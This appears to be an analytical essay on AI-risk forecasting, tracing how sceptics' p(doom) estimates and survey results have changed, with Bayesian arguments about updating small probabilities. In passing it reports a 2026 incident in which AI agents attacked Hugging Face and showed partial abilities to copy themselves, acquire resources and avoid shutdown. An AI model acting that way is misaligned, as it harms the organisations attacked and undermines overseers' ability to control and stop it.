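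Marcus's 3% estimate could also fall for reasons that have little to do with technology. He noted at the time that Musk was losing political influence, and he put the chance of a billion robots within the decade near zero. He doesn't seem to have published a new figure since, so his current estimate may be higher or lower.

### What Marcus denied in September 2026

Jacob Coxon told CNN's Anderson Cooper that humanity might not be here in five years. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Marcus (2026) told readers not to worry about that particular scenario. He defended Coxon against attacks on his character and believed his report that people at the leading companies are frightened. But he doubted that those people know much about how the world works outside their technical field.

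Marcus's main objection was that he had never seen a sophisticated explanation of how machines would kill every last person, even if they were superintelligent, wanted to take over, and could not be unplugged. He thought the best attempt was the 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, but he found its explanation unconvincing.

This is a good reason to doubt that AI will kill everyone by 2030, since systems would have to gain both the motive and the means in about four years. It is a weaker reason to doubt that AI will do so later this century. A weak chess player can't explain how a grandmaster will win, but will still lose. The comparison is limited because people have watched grandmasters win thousands of games and have never seen a superintelligence act. Still, a missing explanation leaves the probability uncertain rather than tiny.

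His argument also depends on "doom" meaning extinction. Humans are hard to wipe out because they live on every continent, but permanently taking power away from them may be much easier and would also be an existential catastrophe.

Marcus wrote that superintelligence is "presumably true eventually", and that machines are not trying to take over "at least not at present nor anytime soon". Neither remark rules out a catastrophe in 2060. The post is also consistent with his earlier figure of 3%. If he still held that estimate, meant it for the period up to 2100, and expected the risk to be spread evenly, only about 0.2% would fall before the end of 2030. Most people would be comfortable telling a worried television presenter that something with a 0.2% chance isn't going to happen.

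Coxon supplied the 2030 date, as in Jensen Huang's case. Unlike Huang, Marcus said in the same post that he expects the situation to change. His denial is therefore qualified, though he probably has not changed his mind since July 2025.

He is alarmed about other things. He thinks people may come to see the help given to OpenAI and Anthropic as "one of the worst things humanity has ever done", because it concentrates so much power in a few companies. He partly blamed warnings of doom for this, saying they attract investors, though the warnings could do that and still be correct.

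In October Marcus warned that AI would lead to loss of life and that self-regulation was not enough (Moriarty, 2026, *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths*). He had already accepted in 2025 that AI might kill some people, and his p(doom) was about whether it would kill everybody, so the warning doesn't imply another rise in that estimate.

### Dates that were there from the start

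Melanie Mitchell, who argued alongside Yann LeCun in the Munk Debate of June 2023, claimed then that AI poses no existential threat in the foreseeable future. She never ruled out a later catastrophe, so she can't be said to have added a time limit since.

"The foreseeable future" is hard to track because its end date moves. If it means about twenty years, Mitchell's claim ran to 2043 when she made it and would run to 2046 if she repeated it today. The period also tends to shrink when a technology becomes less predictable, so a person could keep using the phrase while becoming much less sure about 2040. This report lists Mitchell's later view as *no later statement found*.

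People may also add a date only because someone asks what their estimate means. On 9 September 2026, the developer known as 15, who founded the speech-generating website 15.ai, posted that his p(doom) was under 1% and hadn't changed much. The next day he explained that he meant human extinction because of AI by 2100, and that he expected people to keep finding ways to intervene. He almost certainly meant the same thing both times, although under a strict reading he had qualified his estimate.

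### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

Narayanan, a professor at Princeton, and Kapoor, then a doctoral student there, object to putting a probability on AI catastrophe. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (26 July 2024), they argued that governments should not act on anyone's p(doom). They wrote that a forecaster has only three ways to persuade a sceptic that a probability is right, and that none works for extinction caused by AI.

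One way to estimate a probability is to count how often similar things have happened. An insurer can estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Forecasters call such a group a reference class. AI has no good reference class. People have tried the extinction of animal species, the industrial revolution and accidents that killed many people, but none of these shows how likely anyone is to build a superintelligence or lose control of it.

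Another way is to calculate the probability from a trusted theory. This works for asteroids because astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and know how the frequency of impacts falls as their energy rises, so they can estimate how often a very large one will occur. For AI, the main unknowns are how the technology will develop and how people will govern it, and nobody has a reliable theory of either. Ng's calculation for the Senate resembles this method, but the numbers he multiplied were guesses.

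Narayanan and Kapoor call probability estimates based on personal judgement "feelings dressed up as numbers", and point out that these estimates differ by a factor of 100 or more even among people who have spent months discussing the question.

A forecaster's good record on ordinary questions is very little reason to trust their estimates of tiny probabilities, and Narayanan and Kapoor use a thought experiment to show why. In it, two forecasters, F and G, know the true probability of every event. F always reports it. G does the same, except that he never goes below 1%, even when the truth is one in a million. F is clearly better, but events that rare hardly ever happen, so exaggerating barely hurts G's record.

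They calculate how many forecasts F and G would each have to make for there to be a 95% chance that F had the better score. Under the Brier score, which grades a forecast by the square of its distance from what happened, F and G would each need around a trillion if they forecast different events. If they forecast the same events, luck largely cancels out and roughly 100,000 forecasts would be enough, though few people will ever make even that many.

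This is a strong argument against treating a p(doom) as a measurement, and it applies to an estimate of 0.01% as much as to one of 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor spend more time on why estimates might be too high. For example, they say people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to go into AI research. That may be true, but a reader who accepts the rest of their essay has no reason to replace a high estimate with a near-zero one.

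### Can anyone avoid having a probability?

Hickman (2024) replied to them within a month in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*. Hickman, who disclosed that she worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, argued that stating beliefs as probabilities lets others track who makes accurate predictions about AI, and that it complements other methods such as planning for several scenarios. This is convincing for questions whose answers people can check later, such as whether an AI passes a certain test by next year. Stating probabilities is less helpful for extinction, because no one would be left to check the predictions.

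In Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024), Shapira raised a deeper objection, accusing the pair of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. On the Bayesian view, a probability is a degree of belief, so a person can have one about an event that has never happened.

The best reason to take this seriously is that decisions imply probabilities, whether or not anyone states them. Suppose a safety rule would cost $10 billion and completely prevent a catastrophe whose harm the government values at $100 trillion. If the government rejects the rule only because of its cost, it is acting as though the chance of the catastrophe is below 1 in 10,000, even if it refuses to give a number.

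Narayanan and Kapoor favor policies that are worthwhile at almost any probability of catastrophe. In their later work they recommend making society more resilient to catastrophes in general. This approach works well for precautions with few drawbacks. It is less help with a rule such as restricting the release of open models, where whether the benefits outweigh the harms may depend on whether the risk is 0.01% or 10%. They are right that a probability shouldn't be trusted just because it is a number, and governments should ask for the reasoning behind it. But a government that decides on such a rule without stating a probability is still guessing how likely catastrophe is.

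In The Irish Times' *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), the philosopher Carissa Véliz says that predictions about AI vary widely "because we are clueless". Yet she thinks the superforecasters, people with unusually accurate records in forecasting tournaments, are probably closer to the truth than a group who gave much higher odds. The superforecasters put the chance of extinction by the end of the century at 0.38%. Véliz hasn't adopted that number, but her preference for it over the higher odds suggests she isn't neutral.

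*The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) describes a project that may avoid part of the scoring problem. The project involves Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who developed superforecasting, and has AI systems forecast disasters ranging from the loss of a billion pounds or a thousand lives to the loss of a tenth of the world's population. People will be able to check the forecasts of small disasters, but they will still have to assume that skill at predicting those carries over to enormous ones, an assumption Narayanan and Kapoor doubt.

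### What Narayanan and Kapoor have written since

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who wrote *AI Snake Oil*, have consistently declined to give a probability. *AI as Normal Technology*, their April 2025 paper, argues that AI will transform society over decades, much as electricity did, and that people can keep control of it without drastic measures. They wrote, "We have not tried to quantify probabilities", and described what they saw as the median outcome. They also called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized".

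A median forecast describes the middle of the range of possible outcomes, so it gives little information about the risk of catastrophe. The median outcome could be a fairly ordinary future even if there were a 5% chance of disaster. They also said they didn't know what would come after the world they described, so their forecast doesn't cover the distant future.

In a 2026 interview with Mounk, *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan included existential threats in a list of "valid things to worry about" and said he was glad that people were researching them. He expected many bottlenecks to delay AI's effects, good and bad.

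After Coxon's resignation made p(doom) a household term, Narayanan and Kapoor republished their 2024 essay as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*. In the new introduction, they wrote that current estimates were "no more rigorous than the ones from 2024". They added that they were not accusing forecasters of intending to mislead anyone and had nothing against forecasting in general; Narayanan advises a long-running panel of AI forecasters.

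In their follow-up essay, *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that governments spend far too little on preventing catastrophes. A 2019 report estimated that adequate pandemic preparation would cost most countries $1 to $2 per person per year, but even after Covid, governments have funded only a fraction of what was needed. Narayanan has taught students for years that a chain of failures could take down essentially the whole internet for a long time. He and Kapoor therefore take Dario Amodei's warning about a swarm of agents seriously. They find it somewhat exaggerated but "not obviously outside the realm of possibility", and they want security researchers to study it.

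In the same essay they suggest that warnings of existential risk may be sincere "but simply wrong". That is in tension with their claim that nobody can estimate the risk. They might mean only that the arguments are bad, and the risk could still be large. But if they mean that catastrophe is very unlikely, they have a rough probability in mind.

Either way, they shouldn't count as *figure dropped*, because they never gave a figure. They also shouldn't be listed at 0%, because a person could accept everything they have written and still put the chance of catastrophe at 2%.

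### How to tell a withdrawal from silence

A critic who stops giving a probability may no longer believe the old one, or may not have been asked again. If an interviewer asks directly for the chance of catastrophe and the critic declines to give one, that counts as withdrawing the earlier estimate. We can infer very little from the silence if nobody has asked.

Amodei, who has never been a sceptic, went from giving a probability to giving a conditional answer. He had earlier put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%. In September 2026 Cooper asked him for the probability that AI would cause extinction. According to IBTimes' *(VIDEO) Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*, Amodei answered that a fixed percentage makes the danger sound like "a roll of the dice", when it depends on what companies and governments decide to do. He thought the chance of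 something going wrong was very low on the right path, but on the wrong path could be even higher than the figures people were quoting.

Amodei replaced his number with two conditional estimates. He had just published an essay calling for a slowdown, which suggests he hadn't become less worried. A sceptic who stops giving a figure could also have become more or less worried.

A refusal counts here only if the critic was asked for a probability, and declining a live debate is different from declining to answer. In the autumn of 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the psychologist Steven Pinker to a public debate on AI. Alexander writes in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* that Pinker declined because he considers live debates confrontational, but then answered at length in writing with four arguments. One was that an intelligent system is good at some problems and not at others,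 and can learn about the world only through observation and experiment.

None of the critics with near-zero estimates has clearly added dates or conditions, or stopped giving a probability. LeCun has changed the comparison he uses, but he still answers when asked about extinction. Marc Andreessen gave several long interviews in 2026, but there is no sign that anyone asked him for a probability.

Ng's last dated figure is still the 1 in 10,000,000 that he gave the Senate forum in December 2023. He technically qualified his position by specifying a period of 100 years, which he had not done when he dismissed the danger in June. His view since then is recorded as *no later statement found*. He writes a regular newsletter, so he may well have dismissed the danger again without giving a number, which would make his position *unchanged*. The gap in the record is not evidence that he has lost confidence.

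Booch's last dated statement on catastrophe is also from 2023, when he compared its likelihood to that of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner, so he too is classed as *no later statement found*. Compilers still print his "c. 0%" in the same table as estimates from October 2026, which makes it look as though he has reviewed the latest evidence and kept his view. He may have, but the table shows only that nobody has replaced the entry.

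Rodney Brooks, the roboticist who co-founded iRobot, often appears on lists of AI sceptics because he argues that people expect too much of new technology too soon. He doesn't seem to have stated a probability of catastrophe, and his doubts about the pace of progress are compatible with a wide range of estimates for the century, so there is no initial estimate to measure a change against.

It would help a lot to ask Ng whether he is still as confident, after the attack on Hugging Face, that other AI systems would catch a rogue one.

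## Do people with near-zero estimates move in surveys and forecasting studies?

People with near-zero estimates hardly moved in the two studies that had them debate AI risk for weeks or months. Both studies took place in 2022 and 2023, so they can't show how such estimates respond to later events like the attack on Hugging Face. The typical estimate in surveys of AI researchers has risen since then, but each survey reached a different set of people, so the rise doesn't show that anyone changed their mind.

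### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), said in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policy debates often assume existential risks are big enough to matter, but that people rarely state their beliefs at the outset. FRI ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament to record those beliefs. The tournament brought together superforecasters and experts on the various risks from June to October 2022, according to FRI's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*.

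The 169 participants first made forecasts alone. They then joined online groups made up of either superforecasters or experts, before debating in mixed teams. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that there were 59 questions and that people typically spent dozens of hours on them.

FRI rewarded accuracy on questions that would be answered within a few years. That doesn't work for extinction by 2100, since nobody could collect a prize for predicting it correctly. For distant questions, FRI instead rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts, a method called reciprocal scoring. This gives participants a reason to think hard about the arguments on both sides, but it measures how well they know other people's opinions, which could all be wrong.

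The median superforecaster put the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and the median AI expert put it at 3%. Extinction meant fewer than 5,000 survivors. For a lesser catastrophe, in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The typical superforecaster therefore had a near-zero estimate of extinction but took the chance of the lesser catastrophe fairly seriously.

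After four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views. If the arguments for danger had persuaded careful forecasters who had a reason to listen, the superforecasters' median should have risen noticeably, but it didn't. A steady median can still hide some movement, because people who become more worried can offset those who become less worried.

People with higher estimates can be stubborn in this debate too. The experts were no more open to persuasion than the superforecasters, and the participants most worried about AI also overestimated how worried other people would be in the long run.

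### Eight weeks of argument between sceptics and worriers

FRI tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and a single subject, AI risk. It asked 11 people who were sceptical about the risk and 11 who were concerned about it to find out why they disagreed. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters. The concerned participants were experts recommended by people in the effective altruism community and by staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the project. FRI's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* summarizes the study.

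The participants read background material, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls for eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on this and the median concerned participant spent 31, so a lack of reading by the sceptics is unlikely to explain the result.

| Question | Median sceptic | Median concerned participant |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
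| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| Powerful AI exists by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| AI does severe harm to humanity within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

The sceptics' median rose only slightly, from 0.10% to 0.12%. The median of 11 answers is the sixth highest, so a small change by one person could have caused the rise. Many participants also said their changes had nothing to do with arguments made during the project. *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (Rosenberg 2025), the version published in the journal *Risk Analysis*, presents the study as a test of the limits of this kind of collaboration.

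FRI chose these people because they disagreed strongly, so they are less likely than a random group to change their estimates. This also makes them a good match for LeCun or Ng, who were firmly committed to their views before anyone began comparing their statements.

The definition of catastrophe covered extinction and a practically permanent collapse, such as a population that stays below one million for a million years. A future in which billions of people live comfortably but have lost control to AI wouldn't count. The sceptics' estimate could therefore have been higher than 0.12% under a broader definition of existential catastrophe that included such a future.

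The rest of the table shows more agreement between the two groups than their headline numbers do. Almost everyone expected powerful AI this century. Even the sceptics saw a 30% chance that AI would eventually do severe harm, which for this question included extinction, a large fall in population or very low well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) called this one of the project's most thought-provoking conclusions.

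Much of the disagreement, then, was about timing. Someone who expects people to stay in charge until 2450 will give a very low chance of catastrophe before 2100. But timing doesn't explain everything. If the sceptics' 30% were spread evenly over the thousand years, a little over 2% would fall before 2100, almost 20 times their estimate of existential catastrophe. They must also have thought that the danger would come late, that most of the severe harm would fall short of extinction or collapse, or both.

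The sceptics also doubted that AI systems would commonly develop goals that lead to extinction, and they thought that killing everyone would stay difficult even for an advanced AI. They assumed that the world usually changes slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned group gave more weight to such reasoning and started from a different precedent, the extinction of many large animals after humans arrived.

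### Have the events that would change their minds happened?

FRI asked both groups for *cruxes*, events that could happen by 2030 and would change their estimates. One of the best cruxes was whether METR or a similar evaluator would find an AI that could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The sceptics would treat such a finding as evidence for arguments they had so far found too theoretical. The concerned group would be somewhat reassured if years went by without one.

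| Possible event | Whose estimate it would mainly change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find an AI that can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | Both groups' | No announcement of the full combination seems to exist; the July agents showed parts of it |
| An AI demonstrates harmful power-seeking | The sceptics' | Arguably happened on a small scale in July |
| Technology becomes much more lethal | The sceptics' | No clear case |
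| Research on alignment succeeds | The concerned group's | Not yet; OpenAI said that alignment had failed in July |

It's hard to tell whether evaluators have made this finding, partly because the test is ambiguous. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary on LessWrong asked how to interpret one of the criteria, which might require only that surviving copies start new ones when somebody shuts one down, or might require something much harder, like infiltrating secure private computing clusters. The July agents showed some of these abilities, but they didn't keep running after OpenAI stopped the tests.

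A sceptic who has responded to the evidence as he said in 2023 that he would should probably have become at least a little more worried by now. FRI doesn't seem to have followed up with these 22 people since July. Doing so would be one of the best tests available, because they said in advance what would count as evidence.

FRI estimated that one of the top cruxes would close only about 5% of the gap between the groups, or roughly one percentage point. But percentage points are a bad way to measure a change in a small probability. A sceptic whose estimate rose tenfold, from 0.12% to 1.2%, would no longer have a near-zero estimate, but would be only about one point closer to someone at 20%.

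General progress in AI's abilities and AI's short-term effects on the economy were weak cruxes. Some people with near-zero estimates therefore wouldn't change them much if AI did better on tests than they expected.

### How well did these forecasters predict AI progress?

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that everyone had underestimated AI, and that the superforecasters had underestimated it more. Its figures show the probability each group gave in 2022 to results that AI systems later achieved.

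| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The group with the lower estimate of extinction therefore also underestimated AI more. This is some reason to trust the 0.38% estimate less, particularly if it depended on AI developing slowly. However, Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups performed about equally well across all 38 questions, so the superforecasters' errors on AI don't show that they were poor forecasters in general.

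The comparison is also between groups, so it doesn't show that the individual superforecasters who most underestimated AI were the least worried about it. The group's underestimates and its lower level of worry could both come from expecting the world to change slowly. That expectation works well for most questions about politics and economics, where superforecasters earned their reputation, but badly for a technology improving unusually fast.

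Being wrong about the speed of progress also doesn't mean being wrong about the danger, since a low estimate can rest on confidence that people will keep control. The experts were wrong in the same direction, though by less, so their 3% estimate needs re-examining too.

If low estimates of AI catastrophe were mainly due to people expecting slow AI progress, the estimates should rise when those people expect faster progress. Superforecasters do now expect fast progress. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) regularly surveys experts, superforecasters and members of the public through its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). In the spring of 2026, it asked when an AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert at least eight hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports median answers of 2028 for superforecasters, 2030 for experts and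 2037 for the public. For AGI, assuming that it arrives before 2100, the median was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

The superforecasters in LEAP aren't necessarily the ones who took part in the tournament, so the reversal doesn't prove that individuals changed their views. But superforecasters no longer expect less of AI than experts do, at least on these questions.

### A newer question about catastrophe

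*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a 2026 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, comes close to measuring extinction estimates among people who expect faster AI progress, but it covers a less severe catastrophe. Experts forecast whether AI would directly cause a catastrophe in which more than 10% of the people alive die within five years. They gave separate forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress up to 2030. The institute collected the forecasts between 19 May and 10 June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face.

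| Catastrophe by | Slow progress, median expert | Rapid progress, median expert |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

In the slow scenario, AI is still just a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid one it can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work. The fivefold difference by 2100 shows that many experts think the risk depends heavily on the pace of progress. The 2023 sceptics, by contrast, expected progress in many AI abilities to change their estimates little.

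These answers are not p(doom)s, since humanity could recover from losing 10% of its people. Experts in the tournament thought extinction was about a quarter as likely as a catastrophe of that size. Applying that ratio to the 2026 figures gives 0.5% for slow progress and 2.5% for rapid progress. The conversion is crude, because the ratio comes from different people answering in 2022, but it suggests that an expert could move from a near-zero estimate to a low one just by becoming convinced that progress will be rapid.

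The forecasters disagreed about whether an AI disaster would ever kill as much as 10% of the population. Some expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into acting first. The superforecasters gave a median probability of 70% to an AI event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050, compared with 62% for experts and 35% for the public. So forecasters can expect AI to do serious damage and still think it almost certainly won't end humanity, if they believe people will learn from the damage in time.

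### What AI researchers say when someone asks them all

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has run four surveys of researchers who publish in leading AI journals and conferences. Its lead researcher, Katja Grace, explains the method in the group's *FAQ*. In one question, the group asks for the probability that future AI advances cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This is close to the definition of existential catastrophe used for p(doom), although the question specifies no time period.

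In the 2023 round, the median answer among the 1,321 people who saw this version was 5% and the mean was 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) used the same question with an audience at Harvard and found a mean of 50.5% before the event started, presumably because worried people are more likely to attend a talk about AI risk.

AI Impacts conducted its latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed invitations to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 responses and analysed 1,580 of them. The median on the same question was now 10%, and the mean was 18.3%.

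The doubling of the median overstates the change. People tend to answer in round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a modest share of answers changes. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The 2024 respondents were also a new sample, which could have included more worried people to begin with.

The surveys suggest that expecting faster progress is not closely linked to seeing more danger. Respondents also estimated the year by which there is a 50% chance that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2059 in the 2022 survey, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in 2024. The median estimate of the risk of extinction or disempowerment stayed at 5% between 2022 and 2023, when the expected date moved 12 years closer, but doubled to 10% in 2024, when the date moved only five years closer.

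### How many researchers give a near-zero answer?

A median of 5% or 10% gives little information about how many people are close to zero. In the 2022 round, researchers divided 100% among five possible long-run effects of advanced AI on humanity, ranging from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", with human extinction given as an example of "extremely bad". A quarter of them put 0% on "extremely bad", and 48% put at least 10% on it. Noah Smith noticed a similar split among forecasters.

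In 2022, a near-zero estimate was a common minority view among AI researchers. The format probably produced some of the zeros, because someone who thinks the chance is 0.3% is unlikely to enter it when dividing up 100 points. An estimate of 0.3% still counts as near zero, but perhaps only a few of these researchers thought catastrophe was impossible.

For December 2024, Portfolio reports that 51% of respondents across three versions of the question gave at least 10%, and 26% gave at least 25%. The remaining 49% answered below 10%, but that group includes both people at 5% and people at zero, so the near-zero group could have shrunk, grown or stayed the same while the median doubled.

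People who are optimistic about AI often don't have near-zero estimates of catastrophe. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report that 68% of researchers in the 2023 survey round thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones. Almost half of those optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of an outcome as bad as extinction. Andreessen's combination of great optimism and no fear is therefore not typical, even among optimists.

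Critics mainly fault the surveys for being vague. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in one and later regretted it. He complained in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the survey encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen. Grace replied that it was worth having at least one survey on whether researchers see existential risk as a concern. Van Erven is right that respondents could be imagining quite different disasters, but that makes an answer of 0% as hard to interpret as one of 20%.

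The low response rate is a more serious problem for the latest round, since only about a tenth of the invited researchers answered. Those who did may care more about AI risk than those who didn't. Portfolio adds that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, who publish less than they used to. All the answers also date from well before the incidents of 2026, so they are older than the September publication date suggests.

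### Do sceptics simply not know the arguments?

Severin Field thinks lack of knowledge is an important part of why experts disagree about existential risk from AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts about their familiarity with AI safety ideas and their objections to them. The experts fell broadly into two camps, one that saw AI as a tool people can control and another that saw it as an agent they might not be able to control. Only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, or power-seeking as a means to another goal. The experts least familiar with such ideas were also the least concerned about catastrophe.

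This fits some of the public arguments for near-zero estimates, such as the claim that an AI would need a desire to dominate before it could be dangerous. Someone who has never heard the standard reply to that claim can't have taken it into account. But the sample is small, and Field asked people only once, so the survey can't show whether their familiarity with AI safety or their views on the risk came first. People who are already worried about AI have more reason to read about AI safety, and people who think the subject is silly probably won't learn its vocabulary.

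FRI's adversarial collaboration is better evidence on whether teaching sceptics the arguments would change their minds, because it followed the same people over time. Its sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the subject with people who knew the arguments well and wanted to convince them, and ended with an estimate of 0.12%. Some less informed sceptics might react differently, and Field's respondents may include a few of them. But unfamiliarity seems unlikely to explain LeCun's low estimate, because he has been arguing with Bengio, Aaronson and Yudkowsky about these ideas since at least 2023.

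## How far should the evidence have moved a near-zero estimate?

The evidence should probably have moved a near-zero estimate too little for anyone to notice. A critic who was very surprised by the events of 2023 to 2026 might reasonably raise their estimate about tenfold, but ten times 0.01% is only about 0.1%, and most people would call both numbers zero. So a critic who sounds the same in late 2026 as in 2023 may be responding to the evidence appropriately. Some of the original estimates were probably far too low, though, because nobody could be sure enough of the arguments behind them to justify numbers that low.

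### Odds and Bayes factors

It is easiest to revise a small probability by turning it into odds, which are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. A probability of 20% is the same as odds of 20 to 80, or 1 to 4. Bayes' rule then takes a single multiplication:

new odds = old odds × Bayes factor

The Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. *The humble cosmologist’s P(doom) paradox*, a draft essay, uses the example of a patient with a 1% chance of having cancer, or odds of 1 to 99. A positive result on a test with a Bayes factor of 10 makes the odds 10 to 99, a probability of about 9%.

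Someone who puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 0.01% gives it odds of 1 to 9,999. Evidence with a Bayes factor of 10 multiplies those odds by 10, which raises the probability to about 0.1%.

| Starting estimate | After a Bayes factor of 10 | Factor needed to reach 1% | Factor needed to reach 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | About 101,000 | About 1.1 million |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 101 | 1,111 |
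| 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 111 |
| 2% | 17% | Already above it | 5.4 |
| Exactly 0% | 0% | None is enough | None is enough |

The same news can therefore make one person sound alarmed and another unmoved, even if they agree on how strong it is. Noah Smith's rise from about 1% to 10% requires evidence that multiplies the odds by 11, while Scott Aaronson's rise from 2% to perhaps 5% requires a factor of only 2.6.

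A literal 0% can never move, because zero multiplied by any number is still zero. Someone who held it would have to keep it even while watching the catastrophe happen. But a stated 0% might be 0.4% rounded down, and evidence that multiplied the odds by 10 would raise that to nearly 4%. Marc Andreessen's 0% could be either kind, although his claim that the fear is a category error suggests he means it literally. Grady Booch compared the chance of catastrophe to the chance of all the oxygen in his room moving to one corner. Taken at face value, that estimate would need more than 200 trillion trillion pieces of evidence, each multiplying the odds by 10, to reach 10%.

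### How strong is the evidence since 2023?

Nobody knows the Bayes factor for an event like the attack on Hugging Face. People who argue this way often guess both the starting probability and the factor, a criticism made in the draft essay on the cosmologist. But the factor can't be higher than 1 divided by the chance of seeing the evidence if no catastrophe is coming, because the evidence can't be more than 100% likely if a catastrophe is coming.

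Suppose a critic thought in 2023 that there was a one in five chance of AI agents breaking into another company by 2026, even in a world where AI never causes a catastrophe. The attack should then multiply that critic's odds of catastrophe by at most 5 (its Bayes factor), and probably by less, because such an attack wasn't certain in a world heading for catastrophe either. To get from 0.01% to 10%, the critic would need evidence that they had given at most a 1 in 1,111 chance of appearing in a safe world. It's hard to believe that many people were that sure in 2023 that nothing like the attack would happen.

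The philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this reasoning to AI progress in May 2023, soon after GPT-4 came out. He imagined a sceptic who already thought GPT-6 would more likely than not be very impressive. Seeing an impressive GPT-6 could at most double the sceptic's estimate of the risk. If the estimate rose much more than that, the model's abilities couldn't be the whole reason, because the sceptic had expected them. A sceptic who had expected AI to stall could justify a much bigger increase.

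The many smaller incidents add less evidence than their number suggests. Ten independent pieces of evidence with a Bayes factor of 2 each would have a combined factor of 1,024. But the incidents of 2025 and 2026 have common causes, such as similar training methods and weak monitoring, so after the first few, another was likely even in a safe world. Reassuring evidence has a Bayes factor below 1, so it lowers the total. If the attack has a factor of 4 and OpenAI's success in shutting it down has a factor of one half, their combined factor is 2.

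A combined factor of 10 seems about right for a critic who had given less than a 10% chance to AI agents being this capable and this unruly by 2026. That would raise an estimate of 0.1% to about 1%, the edge of the near-zero range, and an estimate of 0.01% to about 0.1%, still well inside it. A critic who had expected something like this has less reason to change their estimate. Yann LeCun can claim to have done so, since he warned that large language models would be difficult to control. These are rough judgements, but a factor in the hundreds or thousands would be very hard to defend.

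### Why a sceptic should expect to stay put

Someone who reasons consistently and puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 0.01% should be almost certain that their estimate will never reach 10%. Their current estimate has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If that average were higher, they would already have a reason to raise their estimate.

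If they thought there was a 1% chance that they would someday reach 10%, that possibility alone would contribute 0.1% to the average, which is ten times too much. Their other possible estimates couldn't bring the average back down, because no probability can fall below zero. So the chance they give to reaching 10% can be at most 0.01% divided by 10%, or 1 in 1,000. In general, a person at probability *p* should give at most a *p*/*q* chance to ever reaching a higher probability *q*.

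Carlsmith applied this bound to David Thorstad, a philosopher who had put the risk at 0.00002%, or 1 in 5 million. Thorstad should have been at least 99.99% sure that he would never see evidence taking him above 0.2%. (Thorstad later called his figure "too generous" and doubted that anyone could estimate the risk in a methodologically sound way.)

Prominent critics' own estimates therefore implied that few of them would reach 10%, and few have. This isn't evidence that the estimates were right, because people who ignored the news wouldn't have changed their estimates either. Even a thousand consistent sceptics at 0.01% might not include one who reached 10%, since they would all see much the same evidence and would tend to change their estimates together or not at all.

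The bound also applies to a sceptic who is waiting for a particular sign. Carlsmith imagines someone whose estimate is below 0.1% because nobody has published the case for AI risk in a journal like *Nature*. If they see a 10% chance of such a paper appearing, and it would raise their estimate above 1%, their estimate should already be above 0.1%.

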